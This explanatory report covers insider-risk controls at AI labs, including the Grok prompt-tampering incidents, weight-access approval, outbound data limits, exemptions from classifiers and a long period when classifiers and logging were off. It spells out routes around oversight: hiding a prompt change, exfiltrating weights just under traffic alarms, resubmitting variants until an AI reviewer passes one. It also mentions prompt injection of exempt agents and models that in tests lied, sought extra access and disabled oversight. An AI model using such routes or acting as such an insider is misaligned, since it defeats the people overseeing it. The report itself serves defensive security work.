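Suppose a lab has six roles and gives them these permissions:

| Role | Edit the system prompt | Edit classifier settings | Approve a change | Release it | Alter logs |
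|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Safeguards engineer | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Product reviewer | | | Yes | | |
| Release engineer | | | | Yes | |
| Platform administrator | | | | Yes | Yes |
| On-call engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The on-call engineers have a lot of power because they fix failures at night, when nobody else is awake. Everyone at this lab has one role, except two platform administrators who also take on-call shifts. The software initially lets people approve their own changes.

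Putting a harmful instruction into the live prompt requires three permissions: to edit the prompt, approve the change and release it. Hiding the change requires a fourth, to alter logs. Disabling a classifier requires the same permissions, but for the classifier settings instead of the prompt. The numbers below apply to both cases.

No role in the table has all four permissions, so a manager reading it row by row would conclude that a hidden change takes at least two people. But the two administrators who take on-call shifts hold all five permissions, and either could act unseen alone. The lab fixes this in stages:

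| Fix, added to those above it | Smallest group able to make the change | Smallest group able to make it and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Platform administrators may hold no other role | 1 | 2 |
| On-call engineers may only restore an earlier approved version | 2 | 2 |
| Platform administrators lose the power to release | 2 | 3 |
| Three different people must write, approve and release each change | 3 | 4 |

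Reducing the on-call role's access, the most obvious fix, does not prevent hidden changes, because a prompt writer can still approve their own text and a platform administrator can still release it and remove the evidence from the log. Only the last two fixes address this combination of roles.

The on-call engineers can still do most of what they need to at night. If a new prompt makes the model misbehave, they can put the old one back without waking anyone. The lab should limit how far back they can go, because a prompt from last year may have a flaw that somebody has since fixed.

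Four people must now take part in a hidden change, but not all four have to be dishonest. If the approver skims and the release engineer releases anything with an approval, a prompt writer and a platform administrator could make the change by working together. The table also leaves out the power to assign roles. Anyone who holds that power alone can give themselves the other five permissions and make a hidden change without help. Clark and Wilson proposed that whoever controls the list of permissions must not be able to use the permissions on it. A lab could also require a second person for every change to the list.

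### The changes to Grok's prompt

The best-documented cases of staff changing a live model without permission come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network, X.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who he said had thought it would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved, and that the system was working as it should because anyone could read the prompts.

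It isn't clear whether a second person reviewed the change before it went live. VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asking whether people could really alter Grok's prompt without review. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, more careful review might have helped. If the employee made the change alone, xAI needed software that would have blocked it.

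In the second incident, in May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" but didn't explain how, and it hasn't named the person who did it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change.

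Still, the word "circumvented" suggests that some route to the live prompt bypassed review. A lab mapping its permissions has to look for such routes, because a rule requiring approval for every change has no effect where no software checks for approval.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And it would have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. Only the extra checks would prevent an unauthorised change. Publication and monitoring help to catch one that is already live.

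The prompts xAI published soon proved incomplete. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" the night before had changed the bot's behaviour. xAI blamed three lines of instructions, one of which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. He had earlier guessed that different lines were responsible, because those were the ones on GitHub. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish them automatically whenever they went live.

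xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised, so it isn't a third case of a rogue employee. It does show that controls on the prompt file are not enough if other code can add instructions to what the model reads. A lab should therefore treat permission to edit that code as permission to edit the prompt.

Review also can't stop a change that the company itself wants. In the same week, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Publishing such changes may be more useful than reviewing them, since outsiders can at least see what the company has decided.

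xAI was for a time ahead of most competitors on that measure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November comparison of eight developers, found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their main models. But in September 2026 xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed updates to other projects that month and none to the Grok prompts since 18 November 2025. The published copies are probably out of date, although the prompts may not have changed in those ten months.

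Less evidence is available about the promised checks. xAI (2026), the company's risk framework from June of that year, lists system prompts among the safeguards that make Grok refuse dangerous requests. It commits the company to least privilege, role-based access and regular access reviews, and counts insiders among the threats that its security should address. It doesn't specify who must approve a change to a prompt, or commit the company to publishing its prompts. An earlier version, xAI (2025), lets employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, which could help a reviewer whose manager has ignored their objections. Neither document shows whether an xAI employee could still do what somebody did in May 2025.

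### Change control at Anthropic

Change control is the set of rules that a proposed edit must satisfy before it takes effect. In May 2025, Anthropic described its rules for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. The company required extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every commit (a saved change to the code), and a team to own the most critical files.

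A signature shows which key signed a commit and that nobody has altered the commit since. This makes it hard to submit a change under a colleague's name. The signature doesn't show that the change is safe, and a malicious employee can sign their own work. Without named owners, an author may pick a reviewer who doesn't know the code. If the software requires approval from the team that owns the file, somebody who understands it has to agree. In a small team, the same two people may then approve each other's work every week.

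Anthropic was also using its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, Claude re-reviewed minor updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved. This saves a lot of tedious work, but an attacker might well exploit it by getting a harmless change approved and then adding a harmful line as a "minor update". Anthropic said that Claude augmented review, not that Claude's approval was enough by itself. A cautious lab would send any update that touches a critical file back to a person, however small the update.

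Anthropic acknowledged that its controls still had "exceptions and bypasses", which it planned to reduce. It also required outside partners that host its models to have more than one person review code and to control who could approve a model's deployment. There doesn't seem to be a later public account in as much detail, so its current practice may be quite different.

### Whether an AI reviewer is a second party

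Delaney and colleagues expect labs to build their internal models into code review and security monitoring, and warn that this gives attackers more targets. Models also write code, and xAI's 2025 framework lists the share of xAI's code generated by its models among the figures the company may publish. So one copy of a model may write a change and another copy may review it.

An AI reviewer is clearly worth having as a guard against honest mistakes, because it reads every line and its reviews don't get worse at the end of the day. But two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of serious flaws and 80 per cent of those misses have a common cause. By the formula for two approvers who share a cause, about 8 per cent of flaws get past both copies, so the second adds little. A person, or perhaps a very different model, would probably share fewer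 of the first copy's misses. A lab could test this by planting flaws in code and comparing which ones each reviewer misses.

A dishonest employee can beat an AI reviewer in ways that wouldn't work on a colleague, such as submitting different versions of a harmful change until one passes. If the reviewer wrongly passes 5 per cent of harmful changes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A human reviewer would become suspicious long before the twentieth. The lab can fix this by counting rejections and alerting someone after two or three.

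The employee might also be able to change the AI reviewer's system prompt or settings, and anyone who can edit those can in effect approve changes. At the invented lab, if an AI could approve changes and prompt writers could edit its instructions, the smallest group able to make a hidden change would fall from four to three.

The other danger is that the model itself is the insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that an insider is someone with authorised access who does harm with it, deliberately or not, and that AI models now fit this description. In tests, models have lied, tried to gain extra access without telling anyone, and tried to disable their own oversight. The paper cautions that such behaviour in artificial tests doesn't prove that models will do the same in real use. But if a model did want to insert harmful code, a second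 copy of it would be a poor reviewer, because it might have the same aim.

A lab should require a second person to approve changes to the system prompt, the classifier settings, the release program, the logs and the list of permissions, with AI review as an additional check. There are few of these changes, and each one matters. There is a good argument for leaving most other code to AI reviewers, because people can't read code as fast as models can write it, and a person who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day isn't really reviewing them.

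### Agents that use an employee's permissions

Many AI agents work through an employee's account, with some or all of that employee's permissions. Written rules often don't account for this. In their work on US government agencies, Pistillo and colleagues found that most policies on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel". A lab rule that no employee may approve their own change might have the same gap, because it doesn't specify whether an employee may approve a change their agent wrote.

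Suppose Ana and Ben both have permission to write and approve changes, and each has an agent. The number of people who have exercised any judgement over a change isn't always the number of names in the log:

| Who wrote the change | Who approved it | People who exercised judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 2 |
| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Ben, after reading it | 2 |
| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Ana | 1 |
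| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Another of Ana's agents | 1 |
| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Ben's agent, while Ben is at lunch | 1 |

The third row is easy to overlook. A lab may require a human to approve all AI-written code and believe it has two-party control, even when the approver is the person who asked for the code. The last row is worse, because the log records Ben's approval of something he has never seen.

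Employees should not be allowed to approve work done by their own agents, and an agent's approval should never count as a person's. To enforce this, the lab can require approvers to do something an agent can't, such as touch a physical security key, which Anthropic already required of staff requesting access to model weights. The log should also record whether the employee or the agent took each step, since investigators will need to know.

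Some agents have their own accounts and take instructions from a whole team. When a lab maps its permissions, it should assume that everyone who can instruct such an agent holds the agent's permissions. It should also treat whoever requests a change as its writer. Otherwise, a prompt writer at the invented lab could approve a change they had asked a shared agent to write, which the last fix was meant to prevent.

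## Controlling staff access to model weights

Users soon noticed the changes to Grok's prompt because the model behaved differently. Copying a model's weights does not change its behavior, so a lab has to control who can access the weights and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

### An access request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic needs to open a model's weights to find out why it has started giving garbled answers. Under the procedure Anthropic described in May 2025, the engineer must log in with a physical security key, write down a reason, and get a second party to authorise the access at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

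The security key is a small device that the engineer plugs into a laptop. A thief who has tricked the engineer out of a password can't log in without it. The key doesn't stop a dishonest engineer, or malicious software that waits on the laptop until an honest one has logged in. Convenience tends to weaken this step. If the help desk gives a temporary code to anyone who reports a lost key, a thief can get one by phoning. Long sessions also weaken it, because one login may cover a whole day's work. RAND (2024), in a study of weight security that drew on interviews with 32 experts, suggests asking for the key again once about a minute has passed since the last check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the session limit for privileged cloud accounts as one hour, which is long enough to copy a lot of data.

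A written reason for access stops very little by itself, because a thief can lie. It becomes useful when a reviewer compares it with the access log. If an engineer asked to inspect one damaged file and then read every file in the model, the reviewer has grounds to investigate. This works only if the reason is specific. Once staff learn that "debugging" gets approved, they will all write it, and nothing they do afterwards will be inconsistent with it. A form with fields for the model, the files and a task number would be harder to fill in vaguely.

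Approval by a second party is the step that stops a lone thief, whether that is a dishonest engineer or an outsider who has taken over an engineer's account. But Anthropic's description doesn't specify which team the approver comes from or what they must check. An approver from the requester's own team will understand the work, but probably has the same manager, deadline and assumptions, which means a high β in the formula for approvers who share a cause of error. Two colleagues who both need access every day may also start approving each other's requests without reading them. A lab can look for this in its records, where 2,000 approvals in a row without a refusal, typically taking eight seconds each, would show that nobody was checking the requests.

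The approver reviews only the engineer's request for access, then returns to other work. Under the Air Force's two-person rule, the second person stays and watches. A lab could copy this by having a randomly chosen colleague inspect every command the engineer runs on the weights, but that would slow research a lot.

Automatic expiry stops permissions from accumulating. Without it, an engineer who was given access to fix a fault in March could still open the weights in December, and so could anyone who stole the engineer's account. Expiry doesn't remove any copy the engineer made in March. It also does little good if the default period grows from hours to weeks, or if staff write a script that renews each permission as it lapses.

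Some access never goes through these steps. The program that serves a model to customers has to load the weights whenever a machine restarts, even if no colleague with a security key is available, so it needs standing access. An engineer who can change that program may in effect have standing access too, unless code review stops them. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report that it planned to reduce its exceptions and bypasses. It also wanted better figures on whether staff were closing exceptions on time, which suggests that some had stayed open too long.

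### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are large files, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure environments where it keeps them. This is meant to ensure that someone who gets past every other control still needs a long time to steal a whole model. In May 2025 Anthropic called the limits preliminary and the idea experimental. It hoped to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to take a whole model before being caught.

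The time a thief needs to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 18.5 days.

A thief can shorten the copying time by compressing the weights first. Engineers routinely round each parameter to half a byte so that a model can run on cheaper machines, usually with only a modest loss of quality. The table shows how long each version takes to copy.

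| Outbound limit | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed weights (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit has to apply to all the machines together, because ten machines that can each send 10 megabits per second can send 100 between them. A thief might also hide the copy in ordinary traffic. If a group of machines normally sends 1 gigabit per second, and its alarm is set to go off only when traffic rises by 5 per cent or more, a thief could take almost 50 megabits per second undetected and have the full weights in under four days. The limit only slows a theft, so somebody has to be watching for one. If a lab reads its logs once a month, a theft that takes 18.5 days could finish before anyone notices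 it.

RAND's experts disagreed about these bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Both may be right, depending on what a machine is used for. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so machines that only answer questions could send roughly 200 such answers a second through a 10-megabit-per-second connection. The same limit would badly disrupt the work of researchers who move whole models between data centres.

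Outbound limits also leave several kinds of harm untouched:

- Someone inside a data centre can remove a disk. A drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket.
- A dishonest employee can misuse or sabotage the model where it is, without moving the weights.
- Training methods and other research secrets are small enough to leave in an email, or in someone's head.
- A rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, which leave through the front door.

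Anthropic's customers can use its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the company also needs a legitimate route for sending weights to those companies' data centres. An insider who controls that route, or who can raise the limit, could take the weights out in less than 18 days. A lab should therefore require a second person to approve any change to the limit, and that person shouldn't be able to open the weights.

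### The insiders Anthropic left out

Eight days before Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it narrowed the promise they had to meet. These stronger protections are for models that might help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. The company had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, including those by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees.

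A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, divides employees into two groups. Basic insiders have neither lasting nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights", but Anthropic still promised strong controls against them. Sophisticated insiders have lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic excluded them from the standard, along with any insider working for a foreign state.

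The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. An engineer with access counts as a sophisticated insider even if unskilled, and a skilled hacker in the sales department could still be a basic one. Everyone who can use the access procedure described above also counts as sophisticated, because they can all request access. The procedure still applies to them, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would stop them.

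Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision". The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued publicly the day after the protections were announced that the change might be large. Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many employees could get access or explained what counted as a system that processes weights. Greenblatt guessed that anyone who could work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface had access to such a system, which might be a high proportion of the technical staff.

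Greenblatt also doubted that a company could exclude these insiders and still be well protected against outsiders. Criminal gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a control that fails against the employee may also fail against the gang. Anthropic's procedure partly addresses this problem, because a gang that takes over one account still needs a second person's approval. The procedure wouldn't help if the account belonged to someone with standing access.

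Greenblatt also argued that employees who care about security can judge it fairly easily by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. But if the company no longer aims to stop employees from stealing the weights, they can't say it has broken a promise when they find an easy way to do it.

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stolen weights contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's job didn't depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The second reply seems strong because the same security standard was meant to cover models that could automate junior research work.

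Because of the timing, Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had not been meeting the old standard. But Greenblatt also described ways the company could have complied, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. No public evidence settles whether it did comply. Greenblatt also thought that most other AI companies had weaker commitments.

Anthropic's later wording gives the critics some support. In February 2026, the company said in its risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". So, at least by then, Anthropic was leaving these insiders out partly because it couldn't defend against them. Admitting this is better than promising protection the company can't deliver, but the admission also makes "minor" a poor description of the change.

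The exclusion probably still stands. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and kept the exclusion in that month's risk report. It has revised the policy three times since, most recently on 26 May, and none of its published summaries of the revisions mentions insiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists five groups of policy changes since the previous report, including new capability thresholds and redaction rules, and none concerns insiders.

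### Insiders at the cloud companies

A separate dispute concerns staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centres and also build their own models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of AI companies' safety promises, pointed out that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams. He argued that such a team at a cloud company could, with an executive's backing, get unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6 per cent chance in the following year, but wanted Anthropic to follow the policy as written.

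Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company's protections covered its cloud environments without exception. Anthropic also requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including some against their own insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

That answer works only if "insider" can include another company's staff. Habryka and the people Habryka consulted had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own employees. A second Anthropic employee read it more broadly, as anyone with authorised access. But this employee had also assumed that a sophisticated insider needed authorised access to the weights themselves, and couldn't explain why the policy referred to systems that process them. Under that narrower reading, a cloud executive without such authorisation wouldn't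 count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies would cover them.

Part of the disagreement is technical. One participant noted that Amazon designs its servers so that its staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Neither side could show whether an attack on Anthropic's weights would succeed.

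The number of people excluded depends heavily on how the definition is read. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute by publishing rough numbers of its own and its partners' staff with authorised access. It repeated the definition in its February 2026 report but did not settle whether cloud staff count.

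### What RAND asks of labs

RAND's study sets out five security levels. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and is meant to stop a more capable attacker. Level 3 is the first meant to stop insiders, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only level 2.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
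|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Log every access to the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights on servers only, and keep logs that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Approval by more than one person, fewer people with access, and interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Output limits and log protection built into hardware, and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
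| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervision for everyone who enters |

RAND puts criminal gangs and insiders at the same level because stopping them takes similar investment, and because measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as staff. The second reason supports Greenblatt's point about stolen accounts. Anthropic's level 3 has a similar name and covers many of the same criminals, but it leaves out insiders with access, so a reader who assumed the two levels were equivalent would overestimate what Anthropic had promised.

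RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's solution is to give most staff a restricted interface that lets them run or test a model but not copy it. A lab might then have 500 people using the weights but only 20 who could copy them.

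RAND has since extended the levels to research secrets, such as a new training method that makes models cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that such secrets are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief may need only one knowledgeable employee. At level 3, their framework includes a programme to detect insider threats and limits privileged access to when staff need it.

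Level 4 adds a requirement that two people be present for access to the most sensitive secrets, as in weapons custody, and compulsory holidays and job rotation, as in banking. It also adds travel restrictions and a duty to report personal relationships. At level 5, some staff might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to constrain work noticeably, and levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation operates. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be costly, but not on whether the secrets justified that cost.

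OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to compare with Anthropic because they have made different kinds of public statement. In June 2024, OpenAI described a procedure much like Anthropic's: more than one person must approve access to the storage that holds sensitive weights, and research machines can send data only to approved destinations. Google DeepMind instead published a target in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security at roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. RAND's levels don't cover insider threats until level 3, so for a model that is dangerous only because of biology, Google DeepMind's target is no stronger on insiders than Anthropic's. Both companies may have changed their practice since.

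### The 2026 hardening effort

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences and gave it priority over other work, including research. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were using AI agents on a scale that the existing access controls weren't designed for.

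Anthropic reported in August that it had reduced the standing access that staff and automated accounts have to systems holding its model weights or customer data. It had planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights in October 2024, but some form of standing access remained well over a year later. It didn't publish the number of accounts with access before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

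Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This complements the limit on speed, because a machine can now contact only the destinations engineers have listed, and a thief can't just send the weights to a server at home. A thief might still try a listed destination, such as a cloud storage service where both the lab and the thief have accounts. By February, Anthropic had a separate control that stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

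To make these changes, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and rotated some researchers out of model training. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent two and a half months on this, it took about 30 years of engineering time. Only part of that time went to controlling access to weights, and much of it was one-off work.

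Anthropic has also accepted a delay for security more recently. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company was holding back its newest model to develop better protections, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with them by January. The delay was mainly meant to prevent unauthorised hacking, so it doesn't show how much access controls would slow a lab down.

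### A recommended procedure

A lab could combine the best parts of these systems with lessons from finance and weapons custody. The most important choice is to treat copying a full set of weights differently from other work on them, because a lab can't undo the theft of a copy.

| Step | What it is for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do most work through a tool that runs the model but can't copy its weights | Few people need to make a request at all | RAND's level 3 |
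| A request names the model, the files, the task and the time needed | A reviewer can compare it with the log | Finance (emergency accounts) |
| Software rejects self-approval and picks an approver at random from another team | The requester can't choose a friend | Finance (maker-checker), with random choice added |
| The approver must be qualified to recognise a harmful request | A confident explanation isn't enough | Weapons custody |
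| Access ends within hours, and renewal needs a new approval | Permissions don't pile up | Finance (emergency accounts) |
| To copy a full set of weights, two people stay throughout, and a third from another team releases the decryption key | No pair can steal the model | Weapons custody (two-person rule, separately held codes) |
| Someone outside both teams reads the log within a day | Misuse comes to light while there is time to act | Finance (log review) |
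| In an emergency, one person can shut a model down but can't copy it | Urgency doesn't become an excuse for theft | Weapons custody |
| Everyone with access loses it for two weeks a year | Hidden scripts and private arrangements stop working | Finance (compulsory leave) |

It is harder to choose approvers at random when they must also be qualified, because only three or four people may be able to judge a very specialised request. A lab with so few should train more approvers before it relaxes the rule. Compulsory leave does little against a one-off theft, so a lab that is short of time could introduce it last.

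The rule for automated accounts should be equally strict. A program that loads weights should be able to do so only on approved machines, and nobody should be able to log in as that program. Otherwise an engineer could bypass the procedure by using its account.

The amount of working time lost to access approvals depends mainly on the number of requests. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers who each open the weights twice a week. If each request takes 15 minutes of waiting and 5 minutes of an approver's time, the lab loses about 133 hours a week, or 1.7 per cent of its researchers' working time. Approvers will probably stop reading the requests if they have 400 to get through each week. If the restricted tool handles nine-tenths of the work, only 40 requests remain. Approvers could then spend half an hour on each one, and the total would still fall to 30 hours a week, or 0.4 per cent.

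These figures leave out the cost of building the tool, which may be the largest expense, and the experiments that researchers don't try because the tool doesn't support them. They also assume that an approver is always available. A researcher whose job fails at midnight may lose a night's work, and expensive computers may stand idle until morning. A large lab can reduce this by having approvers in several time zones. A small one may have to accept some lost nights, because the obvious alternative, letting night staff approve their own requests, would also let a thief avoid review by working at night.

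## Granting exemptions from a model's safeguards

Someone who can use a model with its safeguards switched off doesn't need to steal its weights. Labs give this access to outside testers, scientists, contractors and their own staff, usually for good reasons, so it needs its own controls.

### Who needs weaker safeguards

Evaluators who have to trick a model past its safeguards will tend to underestimate what it could help an attacker do. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of the company's classifiers. Anthropic scored the successful answers, along with answers from a helpful-only model, by how many useful details they contained. The helpful-only model scored higher on seven of the eight questions, averaging 9.6 points against 6.0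 on one of them. Part of the difference arose because contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. Even so, an evaluator who relied on their answers would have judged the model less dangerous than it was.

Red-teamers, whom labs ask to attack a system to find its weaknesses, need the classifiers off when they are testing whether the model itself refuses, because a classifier that stopped the exchange would hide the model's answer. They need the classifiers on when testing the classifiers themselves.

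Scientists need exemptions because classifiers wrongly block some harmless questions. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new tricks, and the share of harmless questions it blocked in an advanced biology set rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. A vaccine researcher who had a fifth of their questions blocked would probably switch to another company's model or look for a way round the classifier.

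Sometimes the exempt version is a separate product. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, so the decision to invite a customer is also the decision to exempt them from the broader classifiers.

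### Anthropic's scheme for outside users

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants for weaker safeguards on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. The targeted exemptions it introduced in May 2025 grew out of this plan. Its policy at the time required the other controls on an exempt user to provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Besides vetting, Anthropic listed monitoring exempt customers' activity, setting security requirements for them, and using outside firms to watch black markets for their stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that a program sends with each request to identify the customer, so anyone who steals an exempt customer's key may also get the exemption.

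Vetting alone could hardly pass the policy's test, because it happens before any exchanges begin, whereas a classifier checks every exchange. Anthropic also vets the organisation rather than each person in it. The Army laboratory that employed Bruce Ivins could easily have shown that it was genuine. Most of the protection therefore has to come from monitoring after approval. Anthropic's public description doesn't specify who approves an exemption or how long one lasts.

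The exemption scheme may also make the classifiers more secure for everyone else. Anthropic argued that people with a legitimate need have less reason to look for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) if they can apply for an exemption. If fewer skilled people look for jailbreaks, there should be fewer for a would-be weapon maker to copy.

Exempt AI agents are also dangerous because an attacker may be able to take one over. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. An exempt agent that browses the web could end up working on a weapon for a stranger. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers meaningful help with a bioweapon by this route extremely unlikely, partly because hijacked agents would also provide free AI for ordinary work. If hijacking were practical, people would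 already be doing it on a large scale, and nobody is known to have managed that. This argument is fair for mass hijacking, but weaker for an attacker who wants only one exempt agent and will work for months to get it.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The largest known exemption at an AI lab seems to have been unintentional. Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers converse with its models and rate the answers. This feedback helps train later models, and most of the work doesn't require weaker safeguards.

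Anthropic first deployed models with its biological classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that roughly 50,000 people had access and that there were about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

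The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use, but the vendors' traffic had it too. The setting stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

Anthropic left the vetting of the contractors to the vendors. It now says that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. The contractors were therefore subject to neither the normal control nor the careful vetting that Anthropic relies on when it waives that control.

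The gap looks worse when compared with Anthropic's forecasts. In May 2025, it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. It planned to treat a classifier failure that let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a day with such a jailbreak, and it expected these failures to be rare. On the contractor platforms, the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. The comparison is a little unfair, since anyone can use a public jailbreak but only people with access could use these platforms. The models had also presumably kept any refusal training they had received.

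### Why losing the log was worse

If the setting had turned off only the blocking, a dangerous conversation could have gone ahead, but a reviewer might have seen it soon afterwards and asked why it wasn't blocked. The setting also turned off the log, so reviewers saw no sign of questions about weapons on the platforms, whether or not anyone had asked them.

By a rough calculation, a working log might have revealed the gap within two weeks. Anthropic later searched the old conversations and found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. If the classifiers had flagged the same ones at the time, reviewers would have received three or four a day. Excluding those from Anthropic's own teams and from planned red-teaming would have left 62, or about one every five days. The later search used a different model, though, so the classifiers might have flagged more or fewer.

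One switch controlled both the safeguard and its log, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the engineering lessons, recommends keeping the log running whether or not blocking is on. It suggests that a separate service record each task and the current settings before letting a request through. Another program would then compare the lists of requests and answers and raise an alarm if they didn't match. For the contractor case, the program would also need to check that every exchange had a classifier result.

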